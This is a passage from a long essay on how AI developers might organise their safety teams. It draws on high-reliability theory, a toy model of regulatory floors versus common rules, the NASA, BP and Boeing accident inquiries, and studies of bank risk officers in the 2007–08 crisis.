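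Leveson's school objects that people on the front line may not know the whole system, and that their improvisations can have unintended effects. The carrier is also a favourable example, because its crew practised constantly, learned each other's jobs and had many people watching for the same errors. Safety testers at AI developers face a new model every few months, often in a recently reorganised team. They can't count on that much shared practice, so they probably need more of their authority in writing.

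### Different kinds of work in one company

In *Safety management in different high-risk domains* (2011), Gudela Grote, a work psychologist at ETH Zurich, examined what dangerous industries can learn from one another and where the lessons stop applying. She has since sorted approaches to safety by how they handle uncertainty. An organisation can reduce uncertainty with central control, standard procedures and automation. It can absorb uncertainty by giving people on the spot the authority and quick feedback they need to recover from surprises. Or it can deliberately create uncertainty, encouraging experiments within limits to find better ways of working.

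A single organisation needs different ways of working for routine tasks, emergencies and trying new things. A surgical team may do a routine operation in the morning, handle an emergency after lunch and try out new equipment later in the week, and it has to notice when to switch.

The parts of an AI developer's safety function need different structures. Control of access to the weights should follow a strict procedure, because there is little to gain from improvising. Testers exploring what a new model can do need freedom to use their judgement, and alignment researchers need room for experiments that mostly fail. Running all three like a bank's compliance department would lead to poor research, while a company that ran them all like a research lab would eventually lose control of its weights. Anette Mikes and Robert Kaplan similarly think that corporate risk departments should vary with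 the kinds of risk a company faces.

*Approaches to Safety* (Vincent and Amalberti, 2016) uses a comparable scheme for health care. In the ultra-adaptive approach, experts such as deep-sea fishing skippers and trauma surgeons accept danger as part of the job and rely on their own skill. In the high-reliability approach, which Vincent and Amalberti associate with firefighting and planned surgery, a trained team manages known hazards and adapts its procedures together. In the ultra-safe approach, used by airlines and blood banks, regulators and supervisors hold most of the power and keep staff away from dangerous conditions entirely. For example, all European aircraft stayed on the ground when an Icelandic volcano erupted in 2010.

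People often treat aviation as the model for AI safety. Vincent and Amalberti's account suggests that aviation's safety record depends at least as much on refusing to fly in bad conditions as on procedures or organisation charts. An AI developer that copied an airline's safety department but released models on schedule whatever the tests found would lack the equivalent of that refusal.

They also report that safety varies widely within each approach. The rate of fatal accidents in deep-sea fishing differs by a factor of four between French shipowners and by a factor of nine worldwide. Airlines had 0.63 accidents per million departures in Western countries and 7.41 in African ones, a factor of about twelve. So organisations that take the same approach can have very different results. Differences in weather, equipment and money must account for some of this. Even so, a regulator who got every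 developer to adopt the same approach could not assume that they were equally safe.

For AI developers, both schemes support tailoring structure to the kind of work more clearly than tailoring it to the company. Every frontier developer secures model weights, tests for dangerous abilities and decides on releases. These tasks differ from one another far more than OpenAI's release decision differs from Anthropic's. Vincent and Amalberti call healthcare "twenty different industries", yet blood transfusion is highly standardised even in otherwise chaotic hospitals. Similarly, developers could sensibly share a rule for release decisions even if a common rule for alignment research would be foolish.

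Some differences between companies remain, such as size and whether they publish their weights. Size is a better reason for an unusual structure than pace, because a company can decide to slow down but can't decide to have 2,000 more employees next month. Grote points out that companies create part of the uncertainty they then have to manage. OpenAI, for example, sets its own release cycles, even if competitors push it to hurry.

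### Principles for every organisation

Some safety researchers would reject much of this because they believe they have found principles that apply to every organisation. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe list five characteristics of high-reliability organisations. People in these organisations are preoccupied with failure and report near misses even when things go well. They are reluctant to accept simple explanations, pay close attention to day-to-day operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person with the most expertise decide, regardless of rank. If these habits prevent accidents on aircraft carriers and in nuclear plants, AI developers should presumably have them too.

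Grote answers that these principles already assume variation. They rest on the idea that an organisation must be able to switch between ways of working as conditions change. For example, an organisation that lets expertise override rank must sometimes follow rank and sometimes follow expertise. The same principle can therefore call for different structures in different places, and at different hours in the same place.

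Her answer is persuasive about structure. A developer could have all five characteristics whether its head of safety reports to the chief scientist or to the board, although a tester will probably report fewer near misses to a manager whose launch those reports might delay.

Being able to switch between structures requires some fixed arrangements, such as a known way to raise an alarm and agreement on who can call a halt. Vincent and Amalberti say that even the most adaptive hospital departments rely on a core of procedures, and that one of the critical tasks is to identify which procedures staff must follow. Hospitals have far more procedures than anyone can learn, and staff follow them inconsistently. A short list that everyone follows would probably improve safety more than a complete one.

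The evidence for prescribing the five characteristics is also weak. The Berkeley researchers studied organisations that were already doing well. Without an equally close study of organisations that had accidents, it's hard to know whether those organisations lacked the same habits or had them and failed for other reasons.

### When a common rule should win

Even if the best structure varies between developers, that doesn't mean each developer should choose its own. A developer may know its circumstances better than a regulator does, but it may also want less oversight than is good for everyone else. Fishing skippers share the danger they accept, whereas executives who release a model too early mostly put other people at risk, and they lose sales if they release it late.

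Economists study this trade-off as a problem of delegation. A principal, such as an employer or a regulator, depends on an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström analysed principals who limit the agent's options and let the agent choose among those that remain. In 2002 Wouter Dessein showed that a principal often does better by handing a decision to the agent than by making it on the agent's slanted advice. This holds as long as their aims differ little compared with how much the principal doesn't know. In 2008 Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek worked out when the best limit is a simple range, such as "anything above this minimum".

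A simple model shows how this applies to safety structures. Suppose a single number measures how separate safety staff are from the managers who want to release AI models. At 0, they work for the project lead, and at 10, they belong to a separate organisation that reports to the board. Each developer has a best degree of separation, and its loss is the square of the difference between its actual degree and its best one. The best degree varies across developers with variance s². If free to choose, every developer picks a degree that is b below its best, because it is biased towards weak oversight.

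If a regulator puts every developer at the average, the average loss is the variance, s². If developers choose freely, each loses b². The common rule is better whenever the bias b is larger than s, the typical difference between developers. This is the comparison Dessein made, here between the regulator's ignorance and the developer's different aims.

In an example with invented numbers, three developers have best degrees of separation of 4, 6 and 8. If a common rule sets all three at 6, they lose 4, 0 and 4, or 2.67 on average. If they choose for themselves with a bias of 1, they pick 3, 5 and 7 and lose 1 each, so free choice is better. With a bias of 2, they pick 2, 4 and 6 and lose 4 each, so the common rule is better. The average losses are equal at a bias of about 1.63.

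The regulator could also set a floor and let developers exceed it. With a bias of 2 and a floor of 5, the first two developers move up to 5 and lose 1 each. The third still chooses 6 and loses 4. The average loss is 2, which is lower than under either free choice or the common rule.

| Arrangement | Average loss with a bias of 1 | Average loss with a bias of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 6 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
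| Free choice | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Floor of 4 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Floor of 5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Floor of 6 | 1.67 | 2.67 |

Part of the case for a floor doesn't depend on these particular numbers. As long as developers lean towards too little separation, a floor can't do worse than a rule that fixes everyone at the same level, because any developer who goes above the floor moves closer to its own best degree. A floor set at the lowest of the developers' best degrees, here 4, can't do worse than free choice either, because it only moves developers towards their best degree. A higher floor may do better, but it pushes some developers past their best degree.

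The regulator also has to know roughly where the best degrees are. If it wrongly put everyone at 8, perhaps by copying the nuclear industry, the average loss would be 6.67, much worse than under free choice even with the larger bias. In general, a common rule that misses the average by e has an average loss of s² + e². Because so little is known about which structures work for AI developers, this is a strong argument for requiring a modest minimum rather than prescribing an ambitious organisation chart.

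Van de Ven and Drazin also describe switching rules, under which a large organisation may prescribe one structure for one type of unit and another for a different type. A regulator could likewise demand more separation from developers with thousands of employees, or from those that publish their weights. In the illustration, a perfect set of switching rules would put the three developers at 4, 6 and 8, with no loss. But developers would have a reason to present themselves as the type with the lightest duties, so the rules should depend on things that outsiders can check, such as the number of employees, and not on a company's account of its culture.

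Nobody has measured b or s for AI developers, and the gaps in their safety frameworks are only weak evidence of bias. Both probably also differ between elements of organisational form. The best place for testers in the organisation may well vary a lot between developers, but it is harder to imagine a developer that would be safer if nobody had stop authority, or if only the people who built the safeguards checked them. A common floor makes most sense for stop authority and assurance, where the best arrangements vary little and a company under commercial pressure has most reason to skimp.

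### Evasion, change and comparison

The model assumes that developers do what a rule requires. A company could move its testers into a separate department on paper and still let the head of research decide their bonuses. Its official degree of separation would rise to 5 while the real one stayed at 2. Such evasion undermines floors as well as common structures. Developers can also obey a rule without much thought, and Alfred Marcus found that nuclear plants that followed the letter of new safety requirements tended to have worse records than plants that adapted them.

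It also treats the best degree of separation as fixed. A developer that triples in size may need a different structure within a year, and legislators rarely revise a law that fast. A detailed rule could be out of date by the time companies comply. A minimum requirement is less likely to become outdated, provided that developers need more separation as they grow and their models become more dangerous. If better tools made separation less necessary, even the minimum would become a burden.

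A single number also can't capture how reporting lines, resources and stop authority affect each other. A tester who reports to the head of research may be fairly safe from pressure if she has a protected budget and can take her objections to the board. This is another example of equifinality, and a rule based only on her reporting line would miss it.

Finally, the model leaves out the value of comparability. If every developer names one person who answers for a release, an inspector knows whom to question, and a director who moves between companies knows what to ask for. These benefits could justify a common rule even if each company would choose a slightly better structure for itself. But they support common names, records and points of contact more than an identical organisation chart. As Van de Ven and Drazin point out, a uniform rule can't explain differences in performance between the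 units that follow it, because it is the same for all of them. If every developer had to use the same reporting line, researchers couldn't compare developers to find out whether a different one would work better.

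## Who safety staff report to: evidence from accident inquiries

Safety specialists often claim that oversight works only if the people who do it are independent of production. Their evidence comes mostly from accident inquiries, because investigators can trace a warning from the engineer who raised it to the point where it was no longer passed on. The best-known examples come from NASA, BP and Boeing. After a disaster, all three changed who their safety staff or engineers reported to, and all three later had another serious accident. Their histories are therefore also a rough test of whether such changes prevent accidents.

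### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after the O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the boosters. Its director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At Kennedy Space Center, the launch site, most safety staff reported to the supervisors who prepared shuttles for flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that both arrangements lacked the independence that flight safety required.

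On the first nine shuttle flights, engineers found damage to a booster's field joint O-rings only once. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had it. The head of quality at NASA's Marshall centre said afterwards that the data "just jumps off the page at you", but nobody had put it together. After a bad case of erosion in another booster joint, Marshall placed a formal constraint on the next six launches and told no one outside the centre. It also didn't send its monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985 to the managers of the shuttle programme. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued by teleconference that it was too cold to fly, but nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

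The reporting line explains only part of this. In 1983 the programme had stopped requiring reports on many problems that affected flight safety. The director of safety at another centre, Johnson, had proposed the change to streamline the system. Safety staff also had very little time. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%. Together that is about a third of one job, so they would have missed a great deal whoever they reported to.

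The commission asked for a safety office led by an associate administrator who would report directly to the head of NASA and have direct authority over safety work across the agency. NASA created the office the same year and hired George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta, to run it. On the organisation chart, he was as independent as a safety chief could be.

### Columbia

NASA then flew 87 missions without losing a shuttle. On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch.

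The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) says that NASA's new safety office had changed little. The associate administrator set policy and gave advice but had no direct authority over safety work. Safety staff at the centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they were checking. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned about this in 1990, but NASA had not changed it. A programme "bought" safety services from a centre, so the amount of checking depended on what its managers could or would pay. One division chief at Johnson represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at once, and ran a pre-launch review in which he had to assess his own activities. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld observe in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that NASA's safety programme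 had kept its name while most of its important functions disappeared or went to contractors.

NASA headquarters had a written policy that told programmes what they had to achieve on safety and let managers decide how to organise it, as long as they placed safety staff high enough to "maintain independence". A regulator might set a similarly loose standard for AI developers, requiring the same safety functions of each but letting them choose their own structure. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the shuttle programme organised safety as it saw fit, and arrangements differed between centres. Kennedy moved its safety staff into the directorate that processed the shuttles. A requirement for independence achieves little if the managers it is meant to restrain can decide what counts as independent. A rule that leaves structure open should at least specify who pays the safety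 staff.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers studying the foam strike asked for pictures of the wing, but shuttle managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence the pictures could have given them. Emails from worried engineers at two centres never reached the Mission Management Team, which made the decisions. Staff cut a 40-minute briefing on the damage to a three-minute item for that team's meeting. The briefing relied on a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater could handle. The engineers who ran it were working for the first time without guidance from more experienced colleagues in California.

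During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight in 2003, safety staff sat with the engineers, in the evaluation room and on the Mission Management Team, but said almost nothing. The accident investigation board's explanation is that they couldn't do their own detailed analysis. They could approve the engineers' work without checking it, or argue in a meeting against people who knew more. This weakness was different from the one in the 1986 Challenger accident, and a higher reporting line would not have fixed it. An AI developer's safety chief who reports to the company's board but has no computing budget would be in much the same position.

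Independent reviewers can also be wrong. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review NASA's work from outside the programmes. In 1996 the panel examined a contract that was moving much of the shuttle's safety work to a private company, and found no unacceptable new risks. Three years later another review team found that cost-cutting was weakening risk management.

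### The independent technical authority

The Columbia board recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own funding and direct control of the shuttle's safety staff. It also recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would be responsible for the technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly and have sole power to grant exceptions. Headquarters would fund this body, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

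The board had found that NASA's system safety engineers were too cut off from mainstream engineering to affect designs. Its second recommendation therefore called for people who knew the hardware well and had no stake in the launch date, rather than for a bigger safety department. The board borrowed this idea from the US Navy's submarine and reactor programmes. It also admired the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that verifies Air Force launches. Those launches had a 2.9% probability of failure, against 14.6% for commercial ones. But commercial operators may fly different rockets and buy less testing of every kind, so the whole gap can't be attributed to independent verification.

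NASA also opened a separate Engineering and Safety Center that anyone could ask for a technical review. It handled 49 requests in its first six months, according to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004). About a quarter came from the agency itself, and the rest from individual engineers, safety experts and senior managers, at least two of them anonymous. Some people wanted to bypass their own managers, though the requests from senior managers suggest that others wanted a second opinion.

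System safety researcher Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT used a simulation of the shuttle programme to test the planned technical authority. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes the simulation's nine linked models, which covered matters such as launch pressure, staffing and learning from incidents. Each model affected the others over time. For instance, a successful launch raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch again.

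In 200 runs of the simulation, the inputs that described the technical authority varied randomly by up to 30% in either direction. The authority kept risk low for a long time in more than 75% of the runs and failed to do so in the rest. Even in the successful runs the authority slowly weakened, because a long period without accidents made safety look like a solved problem and managers moved resources elsewhere.

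In the failed runs, the authority started with too little money, staff or support and soon lost credibility. When accidents followed, managers put more resources into safety, but by then the authority had too little influence to use them. Its overloaded staff began granting many exceptions so that the shuttle could keep flying.

The failure rate depends on the starting values and the 30% range that Dulac and colleagues chose, so it is not a forecast. The model also can't show whether independence improves safety, because they represented the authority in an earlier scenario by assuming its benefits: better reporting, better reviews and more power for safety decision-makers. The model is more useful for finding weak points in a design. The authority's senior engineers had their own managers and budgets, but they relied on information from "trusted agents" who also worked for the projects.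 An AI developer would recreate this problem if an independent reviewer had to rely on tests run by the team about to launch an AI model.

The simulation also suggested that the number of exceptions granted is a late warning, because it rose only once risk was already climbing. A better early sign was whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, since employees know which jobs carry prestige.

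*Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) later modelled NASA's next crewed programme, drawing on 44 interviews with NASA employees. In the model, giving safety staff more influence greatly improved safety and made the project slightly slower and more expensive. Enforcing the schedule aggressively changed the completion date by less than 2% and greatly harmed safety. These results also depend on the modellers' assumptions, but they challenge the common belief that a company gains much time by overruling its safety staff.

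NASA soon changed the original design. In August 2005, NASA OIG, the agency's inspector general, saw risks to independence in the planned structure but made no recommendations because NASA was already modifying it. That month, seven members of the group overseeing the shuttle's return to flight warned that assessing each reform separately could give a misleading impression of accomplishment (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*). Harwood (2005) reports in *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* that they blamed poor leadership for persistent cultural problems and a loss of engineering rigour.

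The shuttle flew 22 more times before NASA retired it in 2011, and every crew returned safely. This is only weak evidence for the reforms, because NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is about 68%. NASA had also changed the fuel tank and begun inspecting shuttles for damage in orbit, so we can't attribute any improvement solely to the new authority.

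### BP's refinery and its well

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP had divided itself into business units whose leaders signed performance contracts and could largely decide how to meet them. After merging with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, BP moved much of Amoco's central safety work into these units. Safety and engineering staff at the refinery therefore answered to managers with targets for cost and output.

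Operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid poured out of an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it off, leading to an explosion. The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP had considered connecting the unit to a flare in 2002 but had chosen a cheaper option. BP had also pressed its refineries to cut their budgets by 25%, once after its merger with Amoco and again for 2005. Two months before the explosion, consultants reported that workers at the refinery were exceptionally afraid of a catastrophe. The refinery's manager had commissioned that study, so the warning reached him, but executives above him set his budget.

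Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written books on both of BP's disasters, blames this decentralised structure. He argues that engineers whose boss has a profit target will learn which objections the boss welcomes. He thinks technical staff should report through their own line of managers to a senior executive who isn't responsible for a business unit's profits. He contrasts BP with ExxonMobil, which gives its central engineering functions more power and its local managers less freedom over standards. He also objects to explaining accidents by culture alone, since in his view structure largely creates culture.

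A 1998 accident, which Hopkins also wrote a book about, complicates the contrast with ExxonMobil. An explosion killed two workers at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, run by the Exxon subsidiary Esso. Six years earlier, Esso had moved the plant's engineers to its head office in Melbourne, and a royal commission found that operators had lost the engineers' everyday help in understanding the equipment. The move distanced the engineers from the plant's daily pressures, but it also made them less likely to notice what was going wrong there.

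After Texas City, BP set up a central safety and operations function to write common standards and audit the business units. On 20 April 2010 its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. Eleven people died on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

A few days before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, a contractor's calculations had suggested that the well needed 21 centralisers, devices that hold the steel pipe centred in the hole so that cement can surround it. BP had six. An engineering manager arranged for 15 more, but the manager running the well's operations objected that they were the wrong type and would take about ten hours to fit. The engineering manager gave way. The presidential commission on the spill couldn't establish that more centralisers would have prevented the blowout, so this exchange is better evidence of who deferred to whom than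 of what caused the accident.

BP had begun to apply Hopkins's remedy only weeks before the blowout, by separating engineering from operations in its Gulf drilling group. Three days before the blowout, the operations manager emailed his boss that since the separation he no longer knew what he was allowed to decide. Hopkins can fairly reply that BP hadn't gone far enough, because the two reporting lines still met inside the Gulf of Mexico business. But the email also suggests that reorganising carries its own risk. People may not know whose objection counts for some weeks after reporting lines change, and a company that reorganises its safety teams every year will spend a good part of its time in that state.

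BP's next chief executive, Bob Dudley, went much further. He created a safety and operational risk function whose head reported to him, with its own specialists inside the operating businesses and the power to intervene in their work. He also put all drilling under a single wells organisation. By BP's own count, its most serious leaks and similar events fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013. BP also sold many assets over the same period, including the Texas City refinery, so some of the risk passed to other owners. In September 2022, a fire at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers.

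### Boeing's engineers

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave it a false reading. Boeing's engineers had reported mainly to the business managers of each aircraft programme and secondarily to the chief engineer. Some also checked the aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees.

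Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the new system. Boeing told regulators that the system's good performance on a military tanker was evidence enough, although the MAX version had important differences that pilots weren't told about. Investigators for the House transportation committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but none of them told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived undue pressure.

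In September 2019 Boeing announced that its tens of thousands of engineers would report to the chief engineer, Greg Hyslop, who reported to the chief executive. It also created a product safety organisation and a board safety committee. Hopkins recommends roughly this structure.

In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported to the FAA on these changes. It found that the new management structure for employees who do checks on the FAA's behalf left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed. The panel also found that senior managers and the rest of the workforce had very different views of the company's safety culture.

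By then Boeing had had another accident. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to allow a repair, left no record of doing so, and closed it without the four bolts needed to hold it in place. In its final findings in June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The company's procedure for removing parts had had problems for years.

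This accident is weak evidence against the 2019 reform, which changed the reporting line for engineers but not for the people who assemble aircraft. A later case is stronger evidence against it. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the company's FAA-delegated checkers to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the checker had found that the aircraft didn't meet the standards. A separate reporting line couldn't prevent this pressure, because it came from outside the checker's unit, but it may have made refusing easier.

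### The companies nobody investigates

Inquiries have a serious limitation as evidence about structure, because they investigate only companies that had accidents. Suppose that 80 of 100 companies put safety staff under production managers, that the other 20 keep them independent, and that 5% of each group has a disaster. Investigators would study four disasters in the first group and one in the second. They would find dependent safety staff in 80% of their cases, even though structure made no difference. If independence halved the risk, the figure would be 89%. A handful of famous accidents is too few to distinguish between these two possibilities.

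NASA flew 113 shuttle missions with safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme for funding, and 111 of those missions ended safely. In December 2002, before Columbia was lost the following February, an observer could have cited 87 successful flights in a row as proof that the arrangement worked.

Inquiries also influence one another. The Columbia board consulted organisational theorists, including Leveson, before deciding what had gone wrong. Its findings then became standard examples in that field's literature, and NASA asked Leveson's group to help assess the remedy. Kroll and colleagues now draw lessons for AI from well-known disasters, including Challenger and the 737 MAX, and recommend senior roles dedicated to safety. Agreement among several inquiries that independence was missing is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of separate discoveries would be. Unlike most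 inquiries, the Columbia board also looked at organisations with good records, but, like the Berkeley researchers, it chose ones that were already doing well.

Believers in independence can also respond to any accident that follows a reorganisation by saying that the reorganisation didn't go far enough. They may well be right about NASA, which never gave its safety office the authority or money that the commission had in mind. But if they can say this every time, no accident could count against their theory. A fairer test is whether the accident involved the kind of warning that the new reporting line was supposed to protect. By that standard, Columbia counts against NASA's half-finished reform, the door plug accident is weak evidence either way about Boeing's, and Macondo is hard to classify because BP was still changing its structure.

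The inquiries provide much stronger evidence on how warnings fail. Investigators had the emails, distribution lists and meeting tapes, and they didn't need a comparison group to establish that managers refused to request a photograph or that a report went to the wrong person. These records support a narrower claim than safety specialists usually make, which is that people who depend on managers with a deadline for funding, pay or information can find it very hard to press an objection, even when they hold the right post and sit in the right meeting. That is a reason to protect safety staff's funding, pay and access to information specifically. The records don't support moving safety staff far from the work, which went badly at Longford, or relying on a senior title, which achieved little at NASA after 1986.

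OpenAI's July 2026 merger should worry anyone who has read these inquiries. Mia Glaese's job title matters less than whether her testers can get computing time when a research team wants the same machines, who decides their bonuses, and whether they can run their own tests or have to accept researchers' results. A board could find out before an accident by asking for every request for testing time that the company refused in the past year and the name of the manager who refused it.

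## Who risk officers report to: evidence from banks

When US house prices fell in 2007, hundreds of banks entered the same crisis with differently organised risk departments. Researchers can compare the banks that did badly with those that did better, including many that nobody investigated. Accident inquiries can't make that comparison. Banks also publish results every quarter and investors price their shares every day, so it is fairly easy to tell which banks got into trouble.

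A bank's chief risk officer watches risks across the whole company, not just those of one trading desk or one kind of loan. American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* (2007) describes a post that "rarely existed a decade ago" but by then had to cover lawsuits, reputation and interest rates as well as bad loans. Much of the job is adding up risks from different departments. A bank might hold mortgages, lend to a firm that invests in mortgages and guarantee a fund that owns still more of them. Each department could be within its own limit while the bank as a whole would lose a great deal of money if house prices fell.

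A bank's risk officer usually reports to either the chief executive or the board. A chief executive can act on a warning the same day, but is also responsible for growth and may not want to hear it. Directors have less to lose from a warning, but they meet only a few times a year and know the business less well. Before the financial crisis, most banks instead had a head of risk who typically reported to the chief financial officer and had no say in strategy.

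### The board or the chief executive

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares how 372 US banks were organised in 2006 with their shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008. The average bank's shares lost 38%. Banks whose risk officer sat on the executive board did no better than the rest, after adjustment for size, capital and lending.

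The reporting line was also known for 85 of the larger banks. Returns were 24 to 33 percentage points higher where the risk officer reported to the board, and 28 to 37 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive, both compared with the remaining banks. On the smallest of these estimates, $100 put into a bank of the first kind would have ended the crisis worth about $52 more than $100 put into one of the second kind, other things being equal. Return on equity, which is profit relative to shareholders' capital, showed the same pattern.

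But only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of those six had lost 90% instead of 30%, for reasons unrelated to its risk officer, the group's average would have fallen by 10 percentage points. The other 72 banks are also an odd comparison group, because some had no risk officer on the executive board, while at least 20 had one whom Aebi and colleagues recorded under neither reporting line.

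The banks had also chosen their own structures. A cautious board might ask to hear from the risk officer directly and also steer the bank away from risky mortgages. The reporting line would then be a sign of the board's caution, not the cause of the better returns. Economists try to solve this problem with an "instrument", something that changes the reporting line but affects returns in no other way. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid instrument.

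Their results for boards cast doubt on whether access to directors is enough. Banks with more independent directors, or more directors from finance, tended to have lower returns in the crisis, although this was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Aebi and colleagues suspect that these boards had pushed managers to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. If so, a risk officer who reported to such a board would have been reporting to people who wanted more risk.

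The pattern was similar for risk committees. Having one was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting it held per year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On those figures, a bank with a committee did better than a bank without one only if the committee met at least seven times a year. The average committee met four times. Only about 20 of the banks had a committee, so seven is too uncertain to use as a target, but it is plausible that directors who rarely meet add little.

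### Rank, pay and board oversight

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure how much power the risk officer had. They studied 72 of the largest US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets, and scored each one every year from 1994 to 2009. Their index combines six features:

- whether the bank has a chief risk officer or an equivalent
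- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether he or she is among the five best-paid executives
- the officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance
- whether the committee meets more often than average.

A statistical procedure sets the weights in the index, based on how the features vary together. The index does not include who the risk officer reports to, so results based on it neither confirm nor contradict those of Aebi and colleagues on that point.

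The study's main outcome is tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year, or about 12 days. The typical figure was 4.7% a day. Banks one standard deviation higher on the index, roughly the gap between an average bank and a fairly strong one, had tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the next year. That would reduce the typical loss on those days to between 4.1% and 4.4%. In the crisis years alone, banks that had scored one standard deviation higher beforehand had 10.6% lower tail risk. Higher-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in the crisis.

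Investors seem to have valued strong risk functions only during the financial crisis. Banks that had them earned higher share returns in 2007 and 2008, but not in other years. An executive who strengthened the risk department in 2004 might therefore have seen no benefit to share returns until 2007.

This is better evidence than the comparison of seven banks with six, particularly because Ellul and Yerramilli could follow the same bank over time. The link between the index and tail risk remains when they compare each bank only with itself in other years, so a permanently cautious culture can't explain it. A change in attitudes to risk still could, for instance if a frightening loss led a bank to cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. They addressed this with an instrument, which was how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions after the 1998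 Russian financial crisis. The resulting estimates for tail risk were in the same direction but significant only at the 10% level, which is weak support.

They also found that the banks with the worst losses in 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following years and did not improve them more than other banks did. This suggests that some banks have a lasting appetite for risk, which affects both their losses and how they treat their risk officers.

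The index is also rough. Banks have to publish the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and the risk officer was among them in 20.5% of cases. For most of the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a figure slightly below the fifth-highest salary. Where a small bank had no chief risk officer, they counted its chief lending officer as one, although that person may be in charge of making the loans. And when they split the index into the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight, neither had a significant link with tail risk within the same bank over time. So the study doesn't show whether a board should pay its risk officer more or hold more meetings.

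Wells Fargo had the highest index score of all 72 companies before the crisis. In 2016 regulators fined it because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened huge numbers of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. An investigation for the bank's independent directors found that the risk officer in the division where this happened reported to the division's head, and only secondarily to the chief risk officer. The index measures only the standing of one person at the top, so it doesn't cover risk staff three levels down.

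### Risk officers who favoured risk

In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin argue that chief risk officers encouraged banks to hold more new, complex and untested derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower defaults. The study covered the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010, according to the University of Toronto. Around the turn of the century, regulators introduced new policies to control risk-taking, and many banks responded by appointing chief risk officers. The banks' holdings of these derivatives then rose sharply.

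Part of their explanation is that the officers arrived aiming to maximise risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit relative to the risk taken, and so saw unused room below a risk limit as a waste. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell says that risk officers "rebranded themselves" and set about shrinking the gap between the risk a bank took and the risk it was allowed to take. Derivatives let them fine-tune that gap. In *The Rise of Risky Derivatives*, an earlier paper from the same project, Dobbin (2016) connects this to careers, saying that risk experts secured their position by showing that they could help raise the share price.

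Pernell and her colleagues suggest that appointing a risk officer also led to "moral licensing" in the rest of the bank. Psychologists use this term for people's tendency to allow themselves something questionable after doing something good. A trading manager who used to worry about a large position could now assume that the risk officer would object if it was too large.

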